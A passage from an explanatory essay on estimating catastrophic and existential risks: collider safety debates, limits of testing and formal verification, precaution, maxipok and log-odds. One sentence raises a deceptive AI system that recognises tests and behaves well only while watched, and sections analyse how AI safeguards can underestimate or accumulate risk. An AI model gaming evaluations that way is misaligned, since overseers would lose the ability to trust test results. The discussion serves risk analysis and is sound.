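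In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent objected that the first version of Tegmark and Bostrom's correction contained a fundamental error. If a hazard can strike only planets that already exist, and does so at a constant rate, a planet that formed early is no more likely to last until it has observers than one that formed late, so its formation date is no evidence about the hazard. Inferring the risk from the formation date works only for a hazard that would also have destroyed the region before the planet formed, as vacuum decay would. In a revised version, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for spotting loopholes and relied on the Earth's formation date only for vacuum decay.

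Kent also pointed out that on the Brookhaven review's most cautious assumptions, nature's rate might be only ten times the collider's, which would raise the bound 100-fold, to one in ten billion a year. The revised version still uses the factor of 1,000. For vacuum decay, the exact factor hardly matters. One decay per billion years would mean about 14 since the Big Bang. Combining that rate with the 10^47 natural collisions raises the original bound of 2 in 10^36 by little more than a factor of ten.

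None of these mistakes turned out to hide a real danger. This is only weak evidence that P(X|not A) is low for colliders, since nobody would be left to record a fatal mistake.

### Layers of argument about black holes

The next debate concerned the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Johnson describes how the case for its safety kept changing. In 1999, physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might, if space had extra dimensions that made gravity much stronger at tiny distances. A 2003 CERN report stated that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that nobody has observed and that a pioneer of the theory later questioned.

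In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) therefore asked what would happen if the holes did not evaporate.

| Reason for safety | What would have to be true for it to fail |
|---|---|
| Tiny black holes decay almost instantly | Hawking's theory and more general quantum principles are wrong |
| Most would carry an electric charge, and the Earth and Sun would have stopped charged ones made by cosmic rays, yet both survive | Black holes lose their charge but do not decay |
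| If gravity becomes normal beyond about 20 nanometres or less, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun will last | Gravity stays unusually strong over longer distances |
| If it stays strong over longer distances, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, dense stars that are known to survive for over a billion years | Cosmic rays make too few black holes, or white dwarfs fail to trap them |

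The last two layers overlap because the white dwarfs rule out danger if gravity stays strong beyond about 1.5 nanometres. Neutron stars, which are even denser, provide a further check.

This is much better than a single chain of 30 steps, in which any wrong step may ruin the conclusion. Suppose two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail only one time in a million. In the original example, the risk would fall from one in a million to about two in a billion, provided the chance of disaster is still one in a thousand when both fail. But if both rely on an assumption that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, they fail together at least that often, and the risk stays at about one in ten million. More arguments that rely on the same assumption can't reduce it further.

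Kent noticed this problem in the safety arguments for Brookhaven's collider. The supernova bound depends on assumptions about how strangelets behave, so it isn't fully independent of the argument from strangelet theory. If physicists have misunderstood strangelets, both arguments could fail.

In the black-hole case, the dependence between the layers is more helpful, because the failure of the first makes the second more likely to hold. Black holes would shed their charge by a process that relies on quantum principles similar to those behind Hawking radiation. If those principles are wrong, the holes might not decay, but they would probably stay charged, so the survival of the Earth and Sun would show that they are harmless.

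People can also be a common cause of error. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's official safety report, had five authors. Four of them worked in CERN's own theory division, including Mangano, whose paper the report relied on. Johnson wants courts to consider such ties when judging a safety case. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having a "red team" argue for the danger against a "blue team" that tries to assess it objectively.

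The claims also grew stronger as people passed them on. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance", and Ellis and colleagues found "no conceivable danger". According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a CERN committee then called the report "proof" of safety. Johnson reports that Mangano, in a talk, mentioned a probability below 1 in 10^40 that one particular white dwarf would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible. That figure holds only if the astrophysics is right, and the chance that the astrophysics is wrong must be vastly greater.

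A sound argument for one collider may also fail for the next. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated Giddings and Mangano's analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy. Ignoring Hawking radiation, they could rule out charged black holes but found "some loophole" for neutral ones. They also found that a simplification in the earlier paper would miss 30–50% of the black holes that the proposed collider would leave trapped in the Earth. This error hardly affects the earlier conclusion, because Giddings and Mangano had assumed that some black holes would be trapped and examined what would happen next.

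### How far the doubt should go

If an argument may be wrong, the true risk could be lower than reported as well as higher. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, and the chance of error should also make us less sure of an argument that a catastrophe is almost certain. But when the estimated risk is one in a billion, it has very little room to fall, so almost any other value of P(X|not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is wrong, raises the estimate.

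A second objection is that no argument can rule out its own failure, so the doubt never disappears. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments can shrink the doubt until it is small compared with the stakes. They did not think it was small enough for the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, someone willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths would need the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 were seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument.

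Part of that argument was already available. The collider can make black holes only if gravity becomes strong at energies it can reach, and Giddings and Mangano say most physicists think this somewhat unlikely. If someone gives it a 1% chance, everything else has to reduce the risk by only a further factor of seven. The collider's safe operation since then provides limited reassurance, because even a black hole that grew quickly by geological standards could take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth.

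Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. There is no plausible way for this to happen, they say, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. But physicists had described specific mechanisms by which the colliders might cause a disaster. The distinction is sensible, but someone still has to judge which mechanisms are plausible enough to count.

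Finally, the paper's own argument may be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that we should take reported probabilities at face value after all. A reported one in a billion then becomes

0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million

which is about one in ten million. Even someone who strongly doubts the method should therefore raise the estimate a hundredfold.

The correction can also reverse the ranking of two paths. Suppose analysts report a risk of one in a billion for the first path and one in a million for the second. The argument behind the first estimate is new and complicated, with a 1% chance of being flawed, while the argument behind the second has a 0.1% chance. If the risk is 0.1% whenever the argument is flawed, the first path has a total risk of about ten in a million and the second about two in a million. The second path is then about five times safer, although its reported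 risk is 1,000 times higher.

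## What tests and proofs can guarantee

Someone who wants more than an estimate of a path's risk can ask for a guarantee that the risk is below a stated limit. Engineers support such claims mainly by testing a system many times or by proving mathematically that it will behave as intended.

### Passing every test

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing on each use, independently of other uses. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. After n tests without a failure, engineers therefore have "95% confidence" that p is below 3/n. Reaching the same confidence that p is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure.

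As with the limits that humanity's survival record puts on natural hazards, the probability that p is below the limit also depends on our prior, so the 95% is not that probability. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that the two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings". Suppose 90% of similar systems fail just over once in 10,000 uses and the other 10% never fail. After 30,000 uses without a failure, there is still about a 31% chance that our system is one of those that can fail.

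Few people can say exactly what they believed before the tests. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of that belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000". It then uses the prior that gives the least confidence after the tests, out of all those that fit the statement.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how far testing falls short of what some industries require. Critical systems in civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is a reasonable demand, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But if someone starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

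t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failure, which would take one machine about 114,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't guarantee reliability, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini analysed tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Each fix might also have introduced a new fault.

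Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. Faster computers let people simulate far more tests, but people then have to trust the simulation and the program that decides whether each result is a failure. Beyond some point, another million simulated tests adds very little because doubts about the simulation and that program remain.

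### From small trials to a whole civilization

Nobody can test for existential catastrophe in this way. If each century were one trial, 30,000 trials would take three million years, and the first failure would end the experiment. A single safe century gives 95% confidence only that the risk per century is below 95%.

People can still test the parts of a path. A laboratory can test its containment equipment thousands of times, and a company can try out an AI system on a few customers. These trials are evidence about a worldwide deployment only if the deployment resembles them in every way that matters. A trial of one automated trading program, for example, could not reveal a crash that happens only when thousands of copies sell at once. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software, or two tasks, are.

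*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a driverless car that has covered a million miles safely. The paper concludes that the car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. The probability is about 63% if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. But the conditions may change, because people may drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them. Tests could be even less reliable for a deceptive AI system, which might recognize a test and behave well only while it lasted.

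Suppose tests have shown that the risk is at most 0.01%, but there is a 10% chance that the real deployment differs from the tests in some important way, in which case the risk is 1%. The total risk could then be about 0.11%, eleven times the tested limit. Running more of the same tests would hardly reduce it.

The tests may also be too similar. If 30,000 tests fall into 100 groups, and every test in a group must give the same result, they count as only 100 independent tests, and the 95% limit rises from 0.01% to 3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) even describes cases in which seeing some failures lets confidence in a limit grow towards certainty.

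One sensible response is to expand slowly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with a small deployment and uses its safe record to justify a larger one. This limits the damage from early failures. The method works much less well for a danger that appears only above a certain scale, because every deployment below that scale would look safe.

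A good record with earlier technologies is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we began with no idea of its success rate, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next attempt still has about an 8% chance of failing. Littlewood and Strigini think even this estimate is probably optimistic, since the next project may not resemble the previous ones.

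### What a proof establishes

About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Later bridges fail at a rate of less than 0.4% per decade, which Dalrymple and colleagues attribute to a better theoretical understanding of engineering. They want developers of powerful AI to rely on theory in a similar way, an approach they call "guaranteed safe AI". One of their simpler examples is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

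| Part of the guarantee | What it does | In the DNA synthesizer | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system affects its surroundings | How the machine turns an order into DNA | A customer joins harmless pieces together elsewhere |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | The machine must not make any sequence on a list | A dangerous pathogen is missing from the list |
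| Verifier | Checks that the system meets the specification in the model | A proof that covers every possible order | The proof, or the program that checks it, contains an error |

A proof can cover every possible input, which no finite set of tests could do for most systems. If M is the world model, the proof establishes that

P(the system violates the specification, given M) ≤ ε

where ε may be zero. To apply this to the real world, someone has to show that M covers everything relevant that could happen, that the specification rules out the harms people care about, and that the machine in use is the one described in the proof. A correct proof settles none of these.

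Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that where people's behaviour is too hard to predict, the world model could include many things they might do, and the verifier could check that the system is safe in every case. This avoids having to guess how likely each behaviour is. But the more behaviours the model includes, the harder it will be to find a useful system that is safe against all of them.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that nobody can build good enough models for the threats that matter most. For the Perseverance rover's Mars landing, engineers used a formal tool to check that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounted for about 20% of the total risk. Eliminating all software risk would therefore cut the chance of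 failure only from about 50% to 40%.

Biology is harder still to model. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas the human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk critical of these proposals, thinks the modelling they require would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. One reader of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* replied that a synthesizer only has to refuse certain sequences, so nobody needs to simulate a body. That is a fair reply for known pathogens, but someone has to recognize that a new pathogen is dangerous before adding it to the list.

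Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complicated to model, and reply that the guarantee can include uncertainty about the model. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With an ε of one in 10,000 and one step a minute, this lower bound falls to about 36% after a week. The calculation is correct, but it depends on ε, which may be as hard to justify as the original risk estimate.

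They also argue that if AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate models of the world must be possible. This does not follow, because an attacker needs to find only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every plan that might. Their third and more convincing reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

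### Where the work stands in 2026

The British research agency ARIA funds a programme based on these ideas. According to *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency cancelled plans to train specialized AI systems because general ones were improving so quickly. The programme now concentrates on tools that general systems can use to write and check proofs. In May 2026 its director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The programme is focusing first on cybersecurity, where an earlier American project had built verified software that withstood determined attacks, including on a crewed helicopter.

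As proofs become easier to produce, the other two parts of the guarantee will matter more. Ammann says that trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to check carefully. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that formal specifications translated from ordinary language usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning. A proof based on a specification with the wrong meaning would give false assurance. In one study the survey describes, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead an AI agent to complete its task safely.

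The world model has a similar problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists formally reliable world models as a research goal but says that they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models whose errors people can measure. But as *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out, people would still have to check a learned model against reality. For an existential catastrophe, there are again no cases to test.

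*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that a safety claim specify the setting, threats, period and system version it covers. By that standard, a guarantee for this year's system does not cover next year's until someone has checked the changes. This matters when comparing long paths, because most of the technology they involve does not exist yet.

### A limit that allows for several theories

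Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider what to do when nobody knows which model of the world is right. They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories, all consistent with the evidence and one of them correct. The average of the members' estimates of the risk of harm might be too low, but the highest is at least as high as the estimate of the member who is right.

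Some theories are too implausible to take seriously, so Bengio and colleagues rank theories by credence and drop the least credible. A theory stays on the list only if its credence is at least a fraction α of the combined credence of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

| Theory | Credence | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.1% |
| Second | 9.9% | 1% |
| Third | 0.1% | 50% |

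The average chance of harm is about 0.24%. If α is 1%, the third theory is excluded and the highest remaining estimate is 1%. If α is 0.01%, the third theory stays and the highest estimate is 50%. Whether the system may act could therefore depend entirely on α.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays on the list. The real chance of harm is then never higher than the highest estimate on the list. But if the true theory's prior probability is one in a million and we want δ to be 1%, α has to be below one in 100 million. With α that low, some very strange theories could stay on the list and stop the system from acting. The guarantee does not apply if the true theory was never among those considered.

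In a simulated test of the idea, an agent chose between ten slot-machine arms, and a reward above a certain size made the machine explode. With α close to zero, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the safeguard usually underestimated the danger of the riskiest actions.

This method cannot distinguish between rival theories that predict the same past, so the more frightening theory can stay on the list indefinitely and keep the limit high. Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem with records of harm. The theory that an action causes harm and the theory that it causes someone to record harm make the same predictions until the recording system fails.

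### How repetition erodes a limit

A low risk per action can add up to a high total risk. In the slot-machine game, Bengio and colleagues also tried a safeguard that used the true theory and blocked any action with more than a 10% chance of causing an explosion. The agent still died often. If it took 25 actions with exactly a 10% risk each, its chance of dying would be about 93%.

The total risk of several uses is at most the sum of their separate risks, whether or not the uses are independent. But as the number of uses grows, this sum soon becomes too large to be a useful limit. The table shows the limit when the risk per use is at most one in a million.

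| Number of uses | Guaranteed limit on total risk | Total risk if uses are independent and each has a risk of exactly one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 100% | 63% |
| 10 million | 100% | 99.995% |

If a guarantee limits the risk of each use to one in a million, it no longer limits the total risk after a million uses, because the individual limits add up to 100%. The true total might be much lower. For example, if all the uses share one possible flaw, so that they either all fail or all succeed, the total risk is still at most one in a million. But we cannot tell from a limit on each use whether the uses are linked in this way.

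To keep the total risk below 1% over a million uses, the risk per use must be limited to about one in 100 million. Showing by testing that the risk is this low would take about 300 million tests without a failure. If the uses never end, the limits must fall fast enough that their sum is finite, just as the hazards must for humanity to have a chance of surviving forever.

The δ in Bengio and colleagues' theorem covers every step at once, so it does not build up with each step, but the risk of harm from each approved action does. A company that approved many actions one at a time, each with a risk just below its limit, could follow its rule and still be almost certain to cause a disaster.

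### Systems that change themselves

A system that lasts long enough will probably have to change itself, and a proof about the original may not cover the changed version. Eubanks imagines an intelligent robot with a "Rule Zero" against destroying itself. The robot can rewrite its own rules, including Rule Zero. To be sure of never dropping that rule, it would have to work out how every future situation might lead it to change its rules, and how those changes might lead to others.

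Eubanks compares this to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A similar argument applies to Rule Zero. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether a program would ever drop the rule. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, drops the rule if the answer is "never", and keeps it otherwise. Either answer would be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

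This rules out a method that works for every possible system, but people may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. A program that cannot alter Rule Zero and checks every action against it could be fairly easy to verify. Eubanks quotes the computer scientist Byron Cook, who hoped that tools for proving that programs stop could succeed "99.9 percent of the time on programs written by humans".

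A self-modifying system could also refuse any change unless it had a proof that the new version would keep Rule Zero. It would then reject some safe changes because it could not find a proof, and it might have needed one of those changes to survive. Even a perfect proof would cover only the system's own rules, so the robot could keep Rule Zero forever and still walk off a cliff it had failed to notice.

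Eubanks goes further and suggests multiplying any such system's chance of survival by 1 − Ω, where Ω is the probability that a randomly generated program eventually stops, a number that no program can fully compute. This step is much weaker, because the value of Ω depends on the programming language and nobody would build an important system by choosing its program at random. The argument is also hard to apply to a civilization, which Eubanks uses the robot to represent, because nobody has a complete program for a civilization that they could try to check. His more modest advice is better supported. He says a civilization should watch for threats from outside and also study how it might destroy itself, as when a democracy turns into a tyranny.

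### Ruin and precaution

If people cannot show that an action is safe, one response is to forbid it. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend this response in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* for harms that could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. In such cases, they say, nobody should act without being nearly certain that the action is safe, and its proponents should have to provide the evidence. They would leave local or recoverable harms to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They therefore want severe limits on genetically modified organisms, which they think could cause global harm, but consider the possible harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited.

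Their first argument is that repeated risks add up. A one in 10,000 risk of ruin may seem acceptable once, but the same reasoning would make it acceptable every time. After 10,000 independent risks of this size, the chance of ruin is 63%, and it approaches certainty as more are taken. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

They also argue that ruin is an infinite loss because its harm lasts forever, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. The first clear evidence of ruin would be ruin itself, so waiting for evidence of harm would be fatal.

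The argument from repetition is a good reason not to judge each risk on its own. But some risks need to be taken only once, and refusing to act can also risk ruin. Suppose natural hazards have a one in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity each century, and a single project with a 1% risk would end that danger for good. Over the first century, the project is 100 times as dangerous as doing nothing. After about 10,000 years, the total risks are equal. After a million years, the total risk is still 1% with the project, but 63% without it.

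If ruin counts as an infinite loss, and acting and not acting both have some chance of ruin, then both have an infinite expected loss, even if one is a thousand times more likely to end in ruin. Comparing expected losses then gives no reason to prefer the safer option.

Taleb and colleagues say that some natural risks are "practically of probability zero", because life on Earth has survived an enormous number of natural variations over three billion years. That record is good evidence that the natural risk is low, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero, and they mention mass extinctions caused by meteorites and volcanoes. They also argue that even a very small constant risk eventually leads to ruin.

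Precaution is easiest to defend when delay adds little risk and gives people time to learn something useful. A society that could safely wait 20 years to find out whether a new organism would spread out of control would have little reason to release it now. But if it needed the organism to stop a famine or pandemic that might cause permanent collapse, it would also have to estimate the danger of waiting.

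## Choosing the path with the highest survival probability

Precaution gives little guidance on which path to choose when every path, including waiting, carries some risk of catastrophe. An alternative is to take the path with the highest survival probability. Under Bostrom's similar rule, maxipok, people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximize the probability of an OK outcome.

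### The size of the future

Bostrom bases the rule on how much an existential catastrophe would destroy. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. His reason was that the second war would also end a history that might have lasted another billion years.

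If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 people could still live. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average. If people settle space and minds can run on computers, Bostrom's estimate rises to at least 10^52 lives, and even smaller reductions in risk seem to outweigh any ordinary good.

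This arithmetic assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when the person lives or whether they exist yet. Bostrom calls maxipok at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", since morality has other aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. He offers it as a way to set priorities, because altruism is too scarce to waste.

To rank paths by survival alone, even someone who accepts all of this must also assume that the futures humanity might survive into are all worth about the same. The size of the future shows that losing it would be terrible, but it doesn't establish that assumption.

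### Survival and what comes after it

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, reject that assumption. They compare each action x with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money available. P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the person takes action x, and K_x is the expected value of the future if they take it and humanity avoids catastrophe. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline. If a future after catastrophe is worth zero, the action's impact is

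(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The first part, its "existential impact", comes from changing the chance of survival. The second, its "trajectory impact", comes from changing how good the future is if humanity survives.

In their main example, small terrorist groups have gained biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all times.

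| Choice | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 1 | 0.99 |
| World government | 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The world government has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05, so it makes the future worse by 0.04 overall. Someone following maxipok would still choose it, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe and so does not affect the survival probability.

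The numbers are invented, and the world government would be the better choice if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%. In general, the better path is the one with the higher survival probability multiplied by the value of its future if humanity survives. A path with a 90% chance of survival is better than one with a 60% chance as long as its future is worth more than two-thirds as much. A path with a 100% chance is better than one with a 99% chance only if its future is worth more than 99% as much. Maxipok is therefore more reliable when the paths' survival probabilities are far apart than when they are all high.

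The split between survival impact and trajectory impact is partly a convention. Suppose an action raises the chance of survival from 10% to 20% and the value of the future from 1 to 2. The formula attributes 0.1 of the improvement to survival and 0.2 to trajectory. If we valued the extra survival at the new value of the future instead of the old one, the two figures would swap. The total is 0.3 either way, and only the total matters for choosing a path.

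### Whether the future is all or nothing

Maxipok would be safe to follow if every future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, and no action could change that. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption "Dichotomy". Bostrom himself had similarly said that existential risk is a more useful concept when likely futures divide more sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy.

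One argument is that any sufficiently good civilization will eventually become nearly ideal. A version of this argument relies on wealth. Suppose someone's satisfaction is 100 × ln(x) + y, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on doing good. They will never spend more than 100 on themselves, which is half of an income of 200 but only 0.01% of an income of a million. In a very rich future, even people with weak moral motives might therefore spend almost all their income on doing good.

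MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires have no limit, such as the desire to collect star systems. People may also be wrong about what is good, and spend their fortunes on ever more temples to their god. An immortal dictator might know what was good and not care, or avoid hearing any argument that could change his mind. These are convincing reasons to doubt that convergence is inevitable, though they don't show how likely it is.

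A second argument is that value has an upper limit. A future with a hundred billion free and very happy people seems nearly as good as a future could be, and few people would risk extinction for something even better. For example, if value is tanh(W), where W is total wellbeing, a future with W = 2 has 96% of the maximum value, and five times as much wellbeing adds only the remaining 4%.

But there seems to be no similar limit on how bad things can get, since suffering with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad. Terrible futures would then vary enormously in value instead of clustering near zero. If a happy society of a hundred billion people is close to the upper limit, suffering spread across the roughly 10^22 star systems within reach could outweigh any possible good. Even a tiny chance of such suffering could make humanity's survival bad on average, in which case maxipok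 would be exactly the wrong rule.

The third argument is that the best use of resources may be over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, so a future devoted to anything else would be worth almost nothing in comparison. The evidence is mixed. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the claim, but argue that even if it is true, the future could still achieve part of its potential. If different groups divide up space, and those who use resources in the best way control 30% of it, the future achieves about 30% of its potential.

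One reader replied that dividing space among a vast number of groups could support Dichotomy, because the differences would average out. With 1,000 independent groups, each with a 30% chance of using its resources well, the share used well would nearly always be between 27% and 33%, so surviving futures would be worth about the same. But if a change in education or law raised each group's chance to 33%, the future would be about 10% more valuable, with the same risk of catastrophe.

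MacAskill and Assadi also argue that uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. In the world-government example, suppose the authoritarian world eventually becomes as good as the free one if Dichotomy is true, but the 5% loss is permanent if Dichotomy is false. The world government is then the better choice only for someone who is more than 80% confident in Dichotomy. This assumes that the best futures are equally valuable whether or not Dichotomy is true. If they were far better under Dichotomy, less confidence would be enough, but philosophers have no agreed way to compare value across moral theories.

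Another possible defense of maxipok is that everything short of existential catastrophe eventually fades, as past empires have. MacAskill and Assadi think permanent changes this century are at least as likely as extinction. Advanced AI could copy itself exactly and enforce a constitution indefinitely, and distant settlements might be so easy to defend that the first division of space would last forever. They add that if only extinction has permanent effects, people should aim only to minimize the risk of extinction, which is a narrower aim than maxipok.

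### Maxipok as a heuristic

To test maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi restate it as the strict claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is nearly the best overall must also do nearly as well as possible at reducing existential risk. Another reader objected that a rule of thumb is neither true nor false. It may give bad advice in some cases and still be the best rule available, so people should compare it with other rules they could realistically follow.

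That reader also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent changes for the worse would destroy more than 90% of the future's value. Such changes would count as existential catastrophes, so maxipok would cover them. Another reader pointed out that rival governments might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape it.

These are good reasons to keep maxipok for setting broad priorities, and Bostrom never claimed more for it. They are less helpful for choosing between two specific paths, because the person choosing may know that one of them involves a world government. It would then be careless to ignore how the choice affects the value of the future merely because such effects are usually small or hard to predict. MacAskill and Assadi suggest looking for any decision that could change the expected value of the future by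 at least 0.1%, whether or not it affects existential risk.

### Percentage points and log-odds

People who compare paths by their probability of survival must also decide how to measure an improvement. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought humanity was almost certain to die because of AI, proposed measuring progress by the log-odds of survival. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit.

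| Change in survival probability | Percentage points gained | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 50% to 66.7% | 16.7 | 1 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 1.01 |

In log-odds, the rise from 1% to 2% is between 17 and 18 times as large as the rise from 50% to 51%.

The proposal's purpose was partly psychological. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* explains that the goal "humanity survives this century" is either achieved or not, which discourages people who expect failure whatever they do. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so these people can still make visible progress, which Yudkowsky called "dignity". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objects that talk of dying is demotivating, and so may not help people raise the log-odds.

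Percentage points are the right unit for choosing a path, because expected value is proportional to probability. If the future is worth the same in both cases, going from 1% to 2% is worth as much as going from 50% to 51%. When the probabilities of two paths are known, log-odds lead to the same choice, since the path with the higher probability also has the higher log-odds. The two units can lead to different choices when the probabilities are uncertain. Suppose one path has a 10% chance of survival, while another is equally likely to have a chance of 0.1% or 50%. The second path's average chance is about 25%, so it is the better choice. Averaging its log-odds instead gives the equivalent of only a 3% chance, which would lead to choosing the first path.

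Log-odds are better than probabilities for measuring evidence and effort. A piece of evidence with a given likelihood ratio changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting probability. Research might work similarly, with each successful project doubling the odds of survival. One such project would add about 1 percentage point if survival started at 1%, 16.7 points at 50%, and half a point at 99%. A research group could therefore track its progress in bits, counting one bit for each doubling of the odds, but it should convert them into percentage points before deciding whether the work is worth its cost.

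When a risk recurs, log-odds also show differences that are easy to miss in percentage points. Cutting a risk from 0.1% to 0.01% per century adds only 0.09 percentage points to the chance of surviving one century, but it adds about 3.3 bits to the log-odds. Over 1,000 centuries, the same cut raises the chance of survival from 37% to 90%.

### The survival of people now alive

The choice of path also depends on whose survival counts. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers when to launch AI far more capable than humans, counting only the interests of people already alive. This "person-affecting" perspective leaves out the future generations on which the case for maxipok depends.

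Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success would raise life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit falls to 33%.

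A path that is very dangerous for humanity can therefore be safer for people alive today. Under Bostrom's assumptions, someone alive today has less than a 1% chance of being alive in 200 years without superintelligence, but a 69% chance if people launch it now with a 20% risk of killing everyone.

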